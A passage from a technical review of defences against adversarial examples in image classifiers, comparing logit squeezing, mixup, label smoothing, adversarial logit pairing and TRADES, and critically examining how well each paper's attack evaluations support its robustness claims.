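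None of the reported CIFAR-10 networks was trained with only noise or only a penalty, so the contribution of each can't be determined from these results. With α at 0.2, raising the noise level σ from 20 to 30 lowered accuracy under FGSM from 75.10% to 71.93% but raised it under PGD from 31.27% to 38.26%. Shafahi and colleagues argue that this is because weak noise shrinks the gradient gap most, while strong noise extends the effect further from the training images, where a many-step attack searches. With strong squeezing, the same increase in noise barely changed accuracy under PGD.

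One result looks like either masking or a mistake. A network with α at 0.9 and 90.59% clean accuracy kept 33.89% accuracy under PGD, a many-step attack, but only 2.04% under FGSM, a single-step attack that should be weaker. Its accuracy on transferred images was about 10%, the level of random guessing, so Shafahi and colleagues may have tested a damaged copy of the network. They do not comment on the result.

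#### Longer attacks and other checks

Longer attacks reduced the squeezed network's lead. With a σ of 30, its accuracy under PGD on the logit loss fell from 49.73% at 20 steps to 45.33% at 40, 42.36% at 100 and 40.94% at 1,000. The total drop is more than a sixth of the accuracy at 20 steps, though Shafahi and colleagues call it slight. They accept that the network is less robust than the adversarially trained one under such strong attacks.

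They also ran twenty-step PGD on cross-entropy with random restarts. Accuracy fell from 52.30% with one start to 49.86% with nine, and they were reassured that the decline levelled off. Nine starts are too few to justify this reassurance, since they would almost always miss an adversarial image that only one start in a thousand reaches.

Two further checks are also weak. PGD reduced accuracy to zero at a budget of 255, so the attack was not completely broken. However, any budget of at least 127.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy could not have stayed high. At a budget of 50, more than six times the usual one, a thirty-step attack still left accuracy at 14.48%. Plots of the loss around eight images looked smooth along two random directions, but eight images are a small sample, and a local maximum can lie in a direction not plotted.

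#### Transferred images

In their introduction, Shafahi and colleagues highlight a smoothed CIFAR-10 network that kept over 73% accuracy against transferred images, compared with 64% for the adversarially trained network. This comparison favours the smoothed network, because the attack images came from an adversarially trained network and such images transfer best to networks trained in the same way. In a similar test by Summers and Dinneen, an ordinary network with no defence kept 75.1% accuracy against images made on an adversarially trained one, so the 73% figure is little evidence of robustness.

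### Training time and CIFAR-100

Logit squeezing takes less computation than adversarial training, but how much less depends on the comparison. Shafahi and colleagues trained their main squeezed CIFAR-10 network with 160,000 updates. That is a quarter of the computation needed for 80,000 updates of seven-step adversarial training, if each of those counts as eight ordinary updates.

The CIFAR-100 experiment compared logit squeezing (β = 5, σ = 20) with a network trained against an attack of only two steps. The columns on the right give accuracy under a PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss.

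| Training | Clean accuracy | 7 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, 80,000 updates | 69.80% | 30.68% | 22.91% | 18.69% | 18.09% |
| Squeezing, 160,000 updates | 70.21% | 37.08% | 30.91% | 26.47% | 26.00% |
| Two-step adversarial training | 67.94% | 20.08% | 17.08% | 16.49% | 16.50% |

When the attack was lengthened from 7 to 200 steps, the longer-trained squeezed network lost 11 points of accuracy and the adversarially trained one lost less than four. The squeezed network was still well ahead, but two-step adversarial training is a weak baseline. A smaller network that Summers and Dinneen trained adversarially kept 23.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under twenty-step PGD, compared with 17.08% here, though its clean accuracy was only 50.2%.

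The two-step adversarial training run took 34.3 hours, and the longer squeezing run took 28.8. If training time grows in proportion to the number of passes, seven-step adversarial training would have taken about 91 hours. Squeezing would then have saved much more time, but it would also have been compared with a more robust network.

### How these results fit with the broken networks

Mosbach and colleagues also trained networks with logit squeezing and Gaussian noise, but their attacks reduced the networks' accuracy to almost zero. On MNIST, both groups used a perturbation budget of 0.3, and their squeezed networks had similar accuracies under ordinary PGD, 79.13% for Shafahi and colleagues and 70.6% for Mosbach and colleagues. When Mosbach and colleagues tuned the attack and ran it from 10,000 starting points, their network's accuracy fell to 5.0%. Shafahi and colleagues report no tuned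 step sizes or restarts for MNIST, so their 79.13% probably overstates the network's robustness by a wide margin.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to compare. Mosbach and colleagues used a budget of 16/255, double that in Shafahi and colleagues' tests, and even their adversarially trained network was only 6.7% accurate at that budget. Their squeezed network's 1.7% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it would be at 8/255. Mosbach and colleagues also followed Kannan and colleagues' training recipe, whereas Shafahi and colleagues used a wide network and deliberately extreme penalties.

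The attacks also differed in thoroughness. Mosbach and colleagues first searched over step sizes and step counts, which lowered the accuracy of their logit-squeezed network far more than the 100 starts they tried next. Shafahi and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps or up to nine starts, but never both, and they do not report a search over step sizes.

In both experiments, the squeezed CIFAR-10 network was more accurate than the adversarially trained one under the usual attack but did less well under a longer one. Shafahi and colleagues' network therefore probably has some masking too, though it is unclear how much. Its true accuracy at 8/255 could be close to 40.94%, which would be remarkable for a network that never trained on adversarial images, or it could be close to zero. Running AutoAttack on it at 8/255 would largely settle the question.

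### Mixup

Mixup also trains the network on images outside the original set, but it gave almost no protection against strong attacks. Summers and Dinneen trained CIFAR-10 networks on clean images with VH-mixup, a variant they had developed earlier, and attacked them with a perturbation budget of 0.03.

| Attack | Without mixup | With mixup |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.1% | 30.8% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 0.0% | 0.5% |
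| PGD, 10 steps | 0.0% | 0.0% |

They point out that earlier studies had reached different conclusions about mixup. Its inventors reported better robustness to FGSM on ImageNet, while Kannan and colleagues saw no improvement against a stronger PGD attack that aimed for a particular wrong label. Both findings are consistent with the table. Mixup must have changed the gradient at the clean image enough to send a single large step in the wrong direction, but adversarial images still existed, and an attack with ten small steps found one for every test image.

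Mixup probably differs from noise because of where the extra images lie. Standard mixup adds images only on the straight lines between training images, and there is no reason to expect an attacker's perturbation to point towards another training image. Gaussian noise covers every direction around each image, but only sparsely. With mixup, the network can also still respond to steep gradients by widening the logit gaps of unmixed images.

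### Adversarial label smoothing

Goibert and Dohmatob make the labels adversarial and leave the images unchanged. Their method keeps the min-max form of adversarial training, but the inner maximum is over labels. For each image, it chooses the label distribution that gives the highest loss while keeping at least $1-s$ of the probability on the true class. Finding this distribution requires no search, because the loss is highest when all the remaining probability goes to the class with the lowest predicted probability.

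If $s$ is 0.1 and the picture has probabilities of 0.867 for "cat", 0.117 for "dog" and 0.016 for "truck", moving 0.1 of the label to "dog" gives a loss of 0.34 and moving it to "truck" gives 0.54. The method picks "truck" because its loss is higher. Choosing the label this way takes almost no extra time, but training never includes a search for harmful changes to the pixels, the part of adversarial training that exposes the network to attacks.

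The gain over standard smoothing was modest. On CIFAR-10, with a smoothing strength of 0.4, an 18-layer network kept 43.3% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.05, compared with 38.9% for standard smoothing. At a budget of 0.2, the figures were 12.3% and 11.6%, both near chance. Goibert and Dohmatob find no major differences between their smoothing methods overall.

They also compared smoothing with adversarial training using three-step PGD, which took 3 to 15 times as long. They report that smoothing was usually better outside MNIST, but the comparison leaves out their largest network, the 18-layer CIFAR-10 one, because of the time adversarial training would take. They also used too few iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack on that network and on the SVHN one. They acknowledge in a footnote that "more iterations would have broken the models", so the results of that attack on these two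 networks should not count as evidence of robustness.

Their theoretical support also has a problem. In experiments with the linear Gaussian model above, adversarial label smoothing kept more accuracy under attack than the classifier that was most accurate on clean data. But for strengths below 0.5, its loss is convex in the logit and has a single minimum, so Beck and colleagues' theorem applies. Fully minimizing the loss on Gaussian data would therefore give weights in the same direction as that classifier's, and so the same robustness.

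Incomplete training could explain the difference. Weights that start near zero first grow in proportion to the feature means, which would favour the features with larger means, as Goibert and Dohmatob observed. In their example, this also happens to move the weights towards the most robust solution. If this is the cause, the benefit comes from stopping training early rather than from the smoothed labels.

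### Masking parts of the image

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combines a method for masking training images, ConjMask, with a logit regularizer, LogitReg. ConjMask multiplies each normalized pixel value by the normalized gradient of the loss at that pixel, then masks the pixels with the largest products on selected training images. To a first approximation, this product is the amount by which the loss would change if the pixel were set to zero, so the network has to learn without the pixels that currently affect its loss most.

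Zhang and colleagues base ConjMask on an inequality borrowed from quantum mechanics. They describe each training image by its position along some direction and by how steeply the loss changes in that direction, giving more weight to images with a high loss. They prove that the spreads of these two quantities, after a correction for the correlation between them, have a product of at least one half. They interpret this to mean that a network that sharpens its class boundaries must become more sensitive somewhere. The inequality holds for any network, so it does not by itself show that trained networks are close enough to the limit for the trade-off to matter.

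Another problem is that ConjMask selects pixels by the product of their value and gradient. The usual attack can change every pixel by the same amount, so it gains most from pixels with the largest gradients. Suppose one pixel has a normalized value of 2 and a gradient of 0.5, and another has a value of 0.1 and a gradient of 3. The products are 1.0 and 0.3, so ConjMask would remove the first pixel, but the attacker gains six times as much from changing the second.

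Zhang and colleagues report that masking improves robustness without adversarial training, but they expected the improvement might depend on the attack's loss. They added LogitReg for networks that do well against attacks using cross-entropy loss but worse against those using the difference of logits ratio. Such a gap is a warning sign of gradient masking, so the regularizer has to do more than weaken one particular attack.

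Their tests cover CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using twenty-step PGD and AutoAttack's two untargeted versions of PGD, one for each loss. These attacks are a better selection than most of the 2018 and 2019 papers used, but they leave out AutoAttack's more reliable targeted version and the gradient-free Square Attack, either of which could expose masking that the other attacks miss.

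## Adding logit penalties to adversarial training

A logit penalty and adversarial training can run together because they change different parts of training. Adversarial training replaces the training images with perturbed ones, while a penalty adds a term to the loss that the weight update minimizes. With a penalty $R$ on the logits $z$, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)+\lambda R(z)\big],\qquad \delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

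The attack that finds $\delta^*$ doesn't include the penalty, so the code that generates the adversarial images doesn't need to change. Penalizing only the adversarial images' logits adds almost no training time. A penalty that also uses the clean images' logits requires one more forward and backward pass per update, for a total of nine instead of eight with a seven-step attack.

Adding a logit penalty to adversarial training may not combine the full benefits of both. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training already shrinks the logits, so a penalty may duplicate this effect or shrink them too much. The penalty can also weaken the training attack by creating local maxima in the loss surface. The attack may then stop at images that do not fool the network, and the network trains on those.

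### Adversarial logit pairing

Most of the evidence on such combinations concerns adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which Kannan and colleagues proposed in 2018. For a batch of $m$ clean images with logits $z^{(i)}$, and their adversarial versions with logits $\tilde z^{(i)}$, ALP minimizes

$$J+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z^{(i)}-\tilde z^{(i)}\big\|^2$$

where $J$ is the loss of adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues computed $J$ on batches that were half clean and half adversarial, because this kept clean accuracy higher than training on adversarial images alone.

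Kannan and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training teaches the network that a perturbed picture of a cat is still a cat, but not that it resembles one particular cat picture more than any other. Pairing adds this information, which they hoped would lead the network to rely on meaningful features such as the position of the cat's ears. Unlike label smoothing, pairing also gives each adversarial image its own target, with its own ranking of the wrong classes.

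The reported gains on small datasets were modest. Adding logit pairing to adversarial training on mixed batches raised accuracy under PGD from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN. Most pairing weights between 0.5 and 1 worked on SVHN, but weights above 2 gave no benefit.

### The ImageNet claim and its refutation

ALP attracted attention for its result on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without pairing and 0.7% for ordinary training. A different, 101-layer network reached 30.2% with ALP, 1.6% with label smoothing and 0.1% with mixup. Each main figure was the lowest accuracy across a set of attacks with a budget of up to 16/255, but none of the attacks took more than ten steps.

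All the attacks were targeted, meaning that each tried to make the network choose one particular wrong class. ImageNet has many near-identical classes, such as similar breeds of dog, and Kannan and colleagues followed earlier advice that confusing two of these is not a meaningful failure. However, targeted attacks are harder to carry out than untargeted ones, so the reported accuracy was measured on an easier case for the defence.

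Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. When the attack ran for up to 1,000 steps, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced the intended wrong class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

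The attacks needed more steps on the ALP network than on an ordinary one, but at the full budget both networks had roughly zero accuracy. Plots of the loss around test images were sometimes bumpier for the ALP network, with a lower loss close to the original image. A ten-step attack stops too early on this kind of surface.

Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out two ways in which ALP departs from the min-max objective of adversarial training:

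- ALP trains partly on the loss for clean images, whereas the min-max objective uses only the worst perturbed images.
- The training attack on ImageNet aimed for a chosen wrong class instead of maximizing the loss, so the network didn't necessarily train on its worst cases.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that the figures in their paper came from other networks, which they had not released. Mosbach and colleagues add that the released network was trained on clean images plus the pairing term, without the mixed batches that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended. The 0.6% therefore applies to the released network and does not directly refute the 27.9%. Even so, a ten-step evaluation could not have supported the 27.9%, since longer attacks defeated a closely related network almost completely.

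Summers and Dinneen replied that no network was robust on ImageNet at the time, and that Engstrom and colleagues had not tested smaller datasets. Their reply is a fair defence of further work on ALP, but it doesn't explain why the smaller gains occurred.

### How pairing shrinks the logits

Summers and Dinneen argue that ALP works largely by keeping logits small. Expanding the pairing term for one image gives

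$$\|z-\tilde z\|^2=\|z\|^2-2\,z^\top\tilde z+\|\tilde z\|^2$$

The two squared norms are the same penalties that logit squeezing would apply to the clean and the adversarial image. Only the inner product compares the two sets of logits.

Suppose an attack changes the logits of the cat picture from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 3, 1), so that the network now classifies it as "dog". The two squared norms are 20 and 14, the inner product is 14, and the pairing term is 20 − 2 × 14 + 14 = 6. If the network halves all its logits, the term falls to 1.5, although the attack still succeeds.

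The same point holds in general. Multiply every logit by a common factor γ, and the derivative of half the pairing term with respect to γ is

$$\gamma\,\|z-\tilde z\|^2$$

For any positive γ, this derivative is positive unless the two sets of logits are identical, so gradient descent on the pairing term reduces the scale. Cross-entropy on the adversarial images prevents the logits from collapsing to zero, because it can be low only if the classes have different scores.

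Summers and Dinneen also consider each logit separately. An attack usually lowers the true class's logit and raises the others, so pairing pulls the clean image's true logit down and its other logits up, and does the reverse for the adversarial image. Cross-entropy already pulls the adversarial logits in that direction, usually much more strongly. They conclude that pairing's main new effect is to narrow the logit gap on clean images, much as label smoothing does.

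This account is incomplete because the expansion overstates how similar pairing is to squeezing. If the clean and adversarial logits are identical, the three terms cancel and the pairing penalty is zero however large the logits are, but squeezing would still penalize them.

Pairing also constrains the gradients, unlike squeezing or label smoothing. In the linear approximation, the best one-step attack narrows the logit gap by ε times the gradient gap $G$. If the true logit changes by $a$ and the rival's by $b$, then $(a-b)^2\le 2(a^2+b^2)$, so

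$$\|z-\tilde z\|^2\ \ge\ \tfrac12(\varepsilon G)^2$$

A small pairing term therefore requires a small gradient gap, at least for this attack. The network can shrink the gradient gap by becoming less sensitive to the perturbation, which makes it more robust if the logit gap does not shrink as much. It can also shrink all its logits, which reduces the gradient gap without making the network more robust, or lower the pairing term by making the training attack fail. The algebra does not determine which of these happens in practice.

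### How much of the gain squeezing can explain

To test their account, Summers and Dinneen trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The variance of the logits on clean test images was 8.31 with adversarial training and 4.02 with ALP, a reduction of about 30% in standard deviation. The results on adversarial images were very similar.

Adding squeezing to adversarial training, without any pairing, improved accuracy under ten-step PGD. At the best squeezing strength, the gain was slightly more than half of ALP's. Weak squeezing had little effect, and strong squeezing came close to lowering accuracy.

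Adding logit squeezing to adversarial logit pairing (ALP) lowered accuracy at every squeezing strength tested. The proposed explanation is that pairing already shrinks the logits, and that this shrinking and the explicit penalty together overpowered the cross-entropy loss.

The experiment supports the claim that ALP and squeezing overlap, but the effect is small. ALP's advantage over adversarial training was between three and four percentage points, so half of it is less than two points. Ten-step PGD also cannot distinguish a more robust network from one that is only harder for the attack to search. Squeezing without adversarial training had produced large apparent gains by making the search harder, so some of its gain here might have the same cause.

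### The decoupled loss and the full combination

Because ALP ties the strength of pairing to the strength of squeezing, Summers and Dinneen separated them:

$$h(z,\tilde z)+\beta\big(\|z\|^2+\|\tilde z\|^2\big)$$

The function $h$ should make the two sets of logits agree while changing their size as little as possible, and β sets the amount of squeezing. The $h$ used was the cross-entropy between the probability distributions that the two sets of logits produce.

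This choice of $h$ still affects the scale of the logits somewhat. Cross-entropy between two distributions equals the entropy of one plus a measure of how much they differ. When the clean and adversarial logits agree, only the entropy remains, and the network can reduce it by enlarging the logits. For example, doubling two identical copies of the cat picture's logits cuts $h$ from 0.44 to 0.09. When the logits disagree, as in the successful attack above, halving them cuts $h$ from 1.31 to 1.10. Summers and Dinneen describe both effects as mild.

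They also found it hard to choose a weight for $h$ because its size changes during training. Their program therefore rescales $h$ to keep it at a fixed ratio to the adversarial training loss, and treats the scaling factor as a constant when calculating gradients. With this decoupled loss, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 1.9 points higher than with ALP and 5.6 points higher than with adversarial training.

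The full combination adds label smoothing and mixup to the decoupled loss. On CIFAR-10, Summers and Dinneen used a smoothing strength of 0.1 and a ratio of 0.125 between the adversarial loss and the pairing loss, which puts most of the emphasis on agreement between clean and adversarial images. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN they used a ratio of 0.95, which gives more weight to fitting the labels. They had too little computing power to tune these settings much. They also report no runs of the full combination with single components removed, so the results don't show what smoothing and mixup contribute to it.

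### Results on CIFAR-10

All three networks below trained only on adversarial images, apart from the clean images needed for pairing. The perturbation budget was 0.03.

| Attack | Adversarial training | ALP | Full combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 74.0% | 68.5% |
| FGSM | 50.5% | 52.6% | 52.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.1% | 49.1% | 51.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.3% | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 45.2% | 48.3% | 51.1% |
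| SPSA | 45.4% | 46.1% | 47.9% |

The gains held up under 1,000 steps of PGD, unlike those from label smoothing alone. Under SPSA, the full combination's lead over adversarial training fell from 5.9 points to 2.5, and ALP's from 3.1 points to 0.7. Summers and Dinneen accept that both methods probably mask gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD do not reveal, but they maintain that the remaining lead is a real gain in robustness.

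The evidence for that remaining lead is thin. SPSA ran on only 1,000 images, and at an accuracy near 46% the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46\times0.54}{1000}}\approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. ALP's lead of 0.7 points amounts to seven images. The full combination's lead amounts to 25 images, which is more persuasive but still uncertain. If all the networks faced the same sample, the difference between two of them is more precise than the separate figures suggest. Even so, if two networks gave different results on 20% of the images, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, and a lead of 2.5 would be less than two standard errors.

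The 47.9% is also only an upper bound on the full combination's robust accuracy, because Summers and Dinneen report no attacks with many random restarts. Such attacks had caused much of the accuracy loss in networks trained with squeezing or clean logit pairing.

#### The cost in clean accuracy

The full combination lost 7.3 points of clean accuracy and gained 5.9 points under PGD, or 2.5 under SPSA. It therefore classifies more images correctly overall only if attackers alter more than about 55% of them by the PGD figures, or about 74% by the SPSA figures.

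Adversarial training without logit penalties can also trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Summers and Dinneen found that training only on adversarial images, instead of a mixture of clean and adversarial ones, lowers clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points and raises robust accuracy by about as much. Their baseline was already trained this way, but a larger perturbation budget, for example, could take the trade further. A better test would have compared the full combination with an adversarially trained network of equal clean accuracy.

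### CIFAR-100, SVHN and transfer attacks

On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the full combination was again the most accurate under every attack that Summers and Dinneen tried, but by a smaller margin.

| Test | Adversarial training | ALP | Full combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no attack | 50.2% | 44.9% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, 20 steps | 23.6% | 25.9% | 26.6% |
| SVHN, no attack | 85.3% | 82.5% | 83.6% |
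| SVHN, PGD, 20 steps | 38.0% | 38.6% | 39.4% |

The strongest attack tested on CIFAR-100 and SVHN was 20-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, the full combination's lead shrank by more than half under SPSA. A similar reduction would leave a lead of about one point on CIFAR-100 and less than one point on SVHN.

A network trained with the full combination is also a good source of transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, perturbed images made on such a network lowered the accuracy of a separate adversarially trained network to 55.7%, while images from another adversarially trained network lowered it to 58.0%. When an ALP network was the target, the accuracies were 56.4% and 60.8% respectively. Kannan and colleagues had seen a larger effect on ImageNet, where images made on an ALP network cut the accuracy of the best existing defence against transfer attacks from 66.6% to 47.1%.

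The full combination was less impressive as a defence against transfer attacks. Its lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.3%, against images from another network trained in the same way, slightly below the lowest figures for adversarial training (55.7%) and ALP (56.4%). On CIFAR-100, the lowest figures for all three methods were between 31% and 33%.

### ALP under tuned attacks with many restarts

Mosbach and colleagues used restarts, which Summers and Dinneen's evaluation lacked, but tested only ALP and not the full combination. They trained networks with and without ALP and ran the same tuned attacks that had broken squeezing and clean logit pairing. The strongest attack used up to 10,000 starting points. Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy without ALP and then with it.

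| Dataset and training batches | No attack | Usual PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.2 → 98.5% | 0.0 → 96.0% | 0.0 → 88.9% |
| MNIST, half adversarial | 99.1 → 98.3% | 95.6 → 97.2% | 88.2 → 89.9% |
| MNIST, fully adversarial | 98.9 → 98.4% | 95.2 → 96.6% | 88.0 → 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 83.0 → 71.5% | 0.0 → 23.6% | 0.0 → 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, half adversarial | 73.8 → 70.4% | 18.6 → 21.8% | 7.3 → 10.5% |
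| CIFAR-10, fully adversarial | 65.7 → 65.7% | 16.0 → 19.0% | 6.7 → 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean | 53.0 → 53.5% | 3.9 → 17.2% | 0.4 → 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, half adversarial | 46.3 → 45.2% | 25.1 → 26.3% | 9.4 → 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, fully adversarial | 41.2 → 37.0% | 25.5 → 25.4% | 16.3 → 16.5% |

ALP raised accuracy under the strongest attack on every dataset when half of each batch was adversarial, but when the whole batch was adversarial, it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and appeared to lower accuracy on MNIST. Each figure comes from 1,000 images. The gain from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 is about two and a half standard errors, so the difference between these two networks is probably real. Both changes on MNIST are small enough to be due to chance.

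On the fully adversarial CIFAR-10 networks, ALP's gain depended heavily on the attack. It was 3.0 points under ten-step PGD, the same as in Summers and Dinneen's experiment, but fell to half a point under the tuned attack with one start and disappeared with 100 starts. ALP still led by 3.1 points under Summers and Dinneen's 1,000-step attack, which had a similar step size relative to its perturbation budget. The difference may come from the budget, which was slightly more than twice as large in Mosbach and colleagues' tests, or from the architecture.

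In the "clean" rows, ALP computes the cross-entropy on clean images and uses adversarial images only in the pairing term. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this gave at least as much robustness as adversarial training, for about the same computation. On Tiny ImageNet it gave almost no robustness, which agrees with what Engstrom and colleagues found for the released ImageNet network.

Mosbach and colleagues also attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with ALP and then adapted to Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% under the usual PGD to 3.6% under the strongest attack.

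A further experiment tested Engstrom and colleagues' criticism of targeted attacks in training. The networks in the Tiny ImageNet rows had trained against attacks aimed at the least likely class. Switching to untargeted training attacks raised robust accuracy with half-adversarial batches from 9.4% to 17.9% without ALP, and from 13.5% to 20.1% with it. The switch helped more than adding ALP did. Robust accuracy for ALP on clean batches was still only 1.4% after the switch. With untargeted attacks and half-adversarial batches, adding ALP raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points but reduced clean accuracy from 54.7% to 37.4%.

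Mosbach and colleagues conclude that ALP may add some robustness to adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues claimed. They leave open whether even the small gains are real, because ALP can also distort the loss surface.

### ALP under AutoAttack

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), which examines a later variant of adversarial training, treats both ALP and logit squeezing as unreliable because they lead to overestimated robustness. That is a fair assessment of squeezing without adversarial training, but ALP's results against AutoAttack are more mixed.

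*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ALP with PGD-based adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. Each pair of figures again shows accuracy without ALP, then with it.

| Dataset and network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 84.28 → 79.74% | 50.29 → 52.37% | 46.33 → 46.13% |
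| CIFAR-10, wide, 32 layers | 86.87 → 84.18% | 48.77 → 53.55% | 47.78 → 49.68% |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 58.48 → 57.29% | 28.36 → 28.12% | 23.85 → 23.57% |
| CIFAR-100, wide, 32 layers | 59.30 → 58.11% | 28.13 → 28.59% | 23.99 → 24.45% |
| SVHN, 18 layers | 93.85 → 92.54% | 59.01 → 59.13% | 43.02 → 45.67% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD again overestimated ALP's benefit. The 18-layer network's gain of about two points disappeared under AutoAttack, and the wide network's gain fell from 4.8 points to 1.9. On SVHN, ALP gained almost nothing under PGD but 2.7 points under AutoAttack, so masking cannot explain every improvement from ALP. Clean accuracy fell in all five comparisons, by between 1.2 and 4.5 points.

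The 18-layer results come from the point in training when each network did best under PGD. Adversarially trained networks often lose robustness on test images if training continues, and ALP reduced this loss a little. At the end of training, the ALP networks were ahead under AutoAttack on all three datasets, by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 0.9 on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 on SVHN.

#### Pairing without the shrinking

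Liu and colleagues also changed the pairing term so that it ignores the size of the logits:

$$(1-p)\,\Big\|\frac{z}{\|z\|}-\frac{\tilde z}{\|\tilde z\|}\Big\|^2$$

$p$ is the probability that the network gives the true class on the clean image, so images that it already classifies confidently count for less. Dividing each logit vector by its own length removes the two squared norms from the expansion, so the distance depends only on the angle between the vectors. For the cat picture and its adversarial version, the squared distance stays at 0.33 even if the network halves its logits. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also compares clean and adversarial logits by the angle between them, in a loss that trainers can add to several forms of adversarial training.

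If ALP helped mainly by shrinking the logits, normalized pairing should help less. Liu and colleagues tested each version with a method that averages the network's weights across passes through the training data. The figures are for the wide network.

| Training, all with weight averaging | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.56% | 48.35% | 29.47% |
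| With ALP | 83.35% | 52.35% | 28.94% |
| With normalized pairing | 85.04% | 53.83% | 30.07% |

Normalized pairing did better than ALP on both datasets and lost less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. This counts against Summers and Dinneen's view that logit regularization accounts for about half of ALP's benefit, although the extra factor of $1-p$ may explain some of the difference. Another possibility is that small logits do help, but adversarial training had already made them small enough.

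## Later combinations and what they add

Most adversarial training methods that followed ALP still add a loss term based on the network's outputs, but few try to make the logits small. Instead, they compare probabilities or the direction of the logit vector, or soften the labels. The gains under AutoAttack range from almost nothing to about five percentage points, and ordinary training settings can matter just as much. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

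### TRADES and the pairing of probabilities

TRADES, the method proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), starts by splitting the robust error, which is the share of images that the network gets wrong under attack. Part of it is the natural error, from images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. The rest is the boundary error, from images that the network labels correctly but that lie within the budget of a class boundary. The loss has one term for each part:

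$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

$p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for the image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$, is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The cross-entropy term uses only the clean image and its label. The divergence term pushes the class boundaries away from the image, and β sets how much clean accuracy to trade for this. The training attack searches for the perturbation that changes the probabilities most. It has to start from a slightly noisy image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

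ALP compares logits, whereas TRADES compares probabilities. If an attack adds 1 to all three logits of the cat picture, the probabilities stay the same, so TRADES's divergence is zero, but ALP's pairing term is 3. ALP also penalizes harmless changes in confidence. If an attack lowers clean logits of (20, 0, 0) to (10, 0, 0), the pairing term is 100 but the divergence is below 0.0001.

This also means that TRADES, unlike ALP, does not always favour small logits. The successful attack that changed the cat picture's logits from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 3, 1) gives a divergence of 0.87, and halving all the logits cuts it to 0.27. But for the failed attack in the last example, enlarging the logits reduces the divergence further.

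Liu and colleagues included both TRADES and ALP in their 2025 comparison. TRADES was more accurate than ALP under AutoAttack in all five combinations of dataset and network, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but less accurate on clean images in four of them. An entry based on TRADES won the final round of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge.

#### How much of the gain comes from weight decay

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that published methods differed in settings that their papers hardly discussed. One was weight decay, a penalty on the size of the network's weights, for which three values were common. They retrained a wide 34-layer network with the same settings for both methods and tested it with AutoAttack.

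| Training | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| Adversarial training | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 84.50% | 50.94% |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 84.04% | 53.83% |

At the same weight decay, TRADES has higher robust accuracy than adversarial training, by 2.2 points at 0.0002 and 1.6 points at 0.0005. However, the original TRADES code used 0.0002, while a well-known implementation of adversarial training used 0.0005. Comparing the two as published would put adversarial training ahead by 1.3 points. Weight decay hardly affects clean accuracy, so a researcher who looked only at clean images would not notice its effect on robustness.

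Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error. At the higher weight decay, TRADES has a lower boundary error than adversarial training (30.2% versus 33.9%, as measured by AutoAttack) but a higher natural error (16.0% versus 13.9%).

### A bounded function before softmax

Kanai and colleagues limit the logits through the network's design and leave the loss alone. Unlike tanh, which always rises with its input, their bounded logit function rises and then turns back:

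$$g(z)=2\big\{z\sigma(z)+\sigma(z)-z\sigma(z)^2\big\}-1,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

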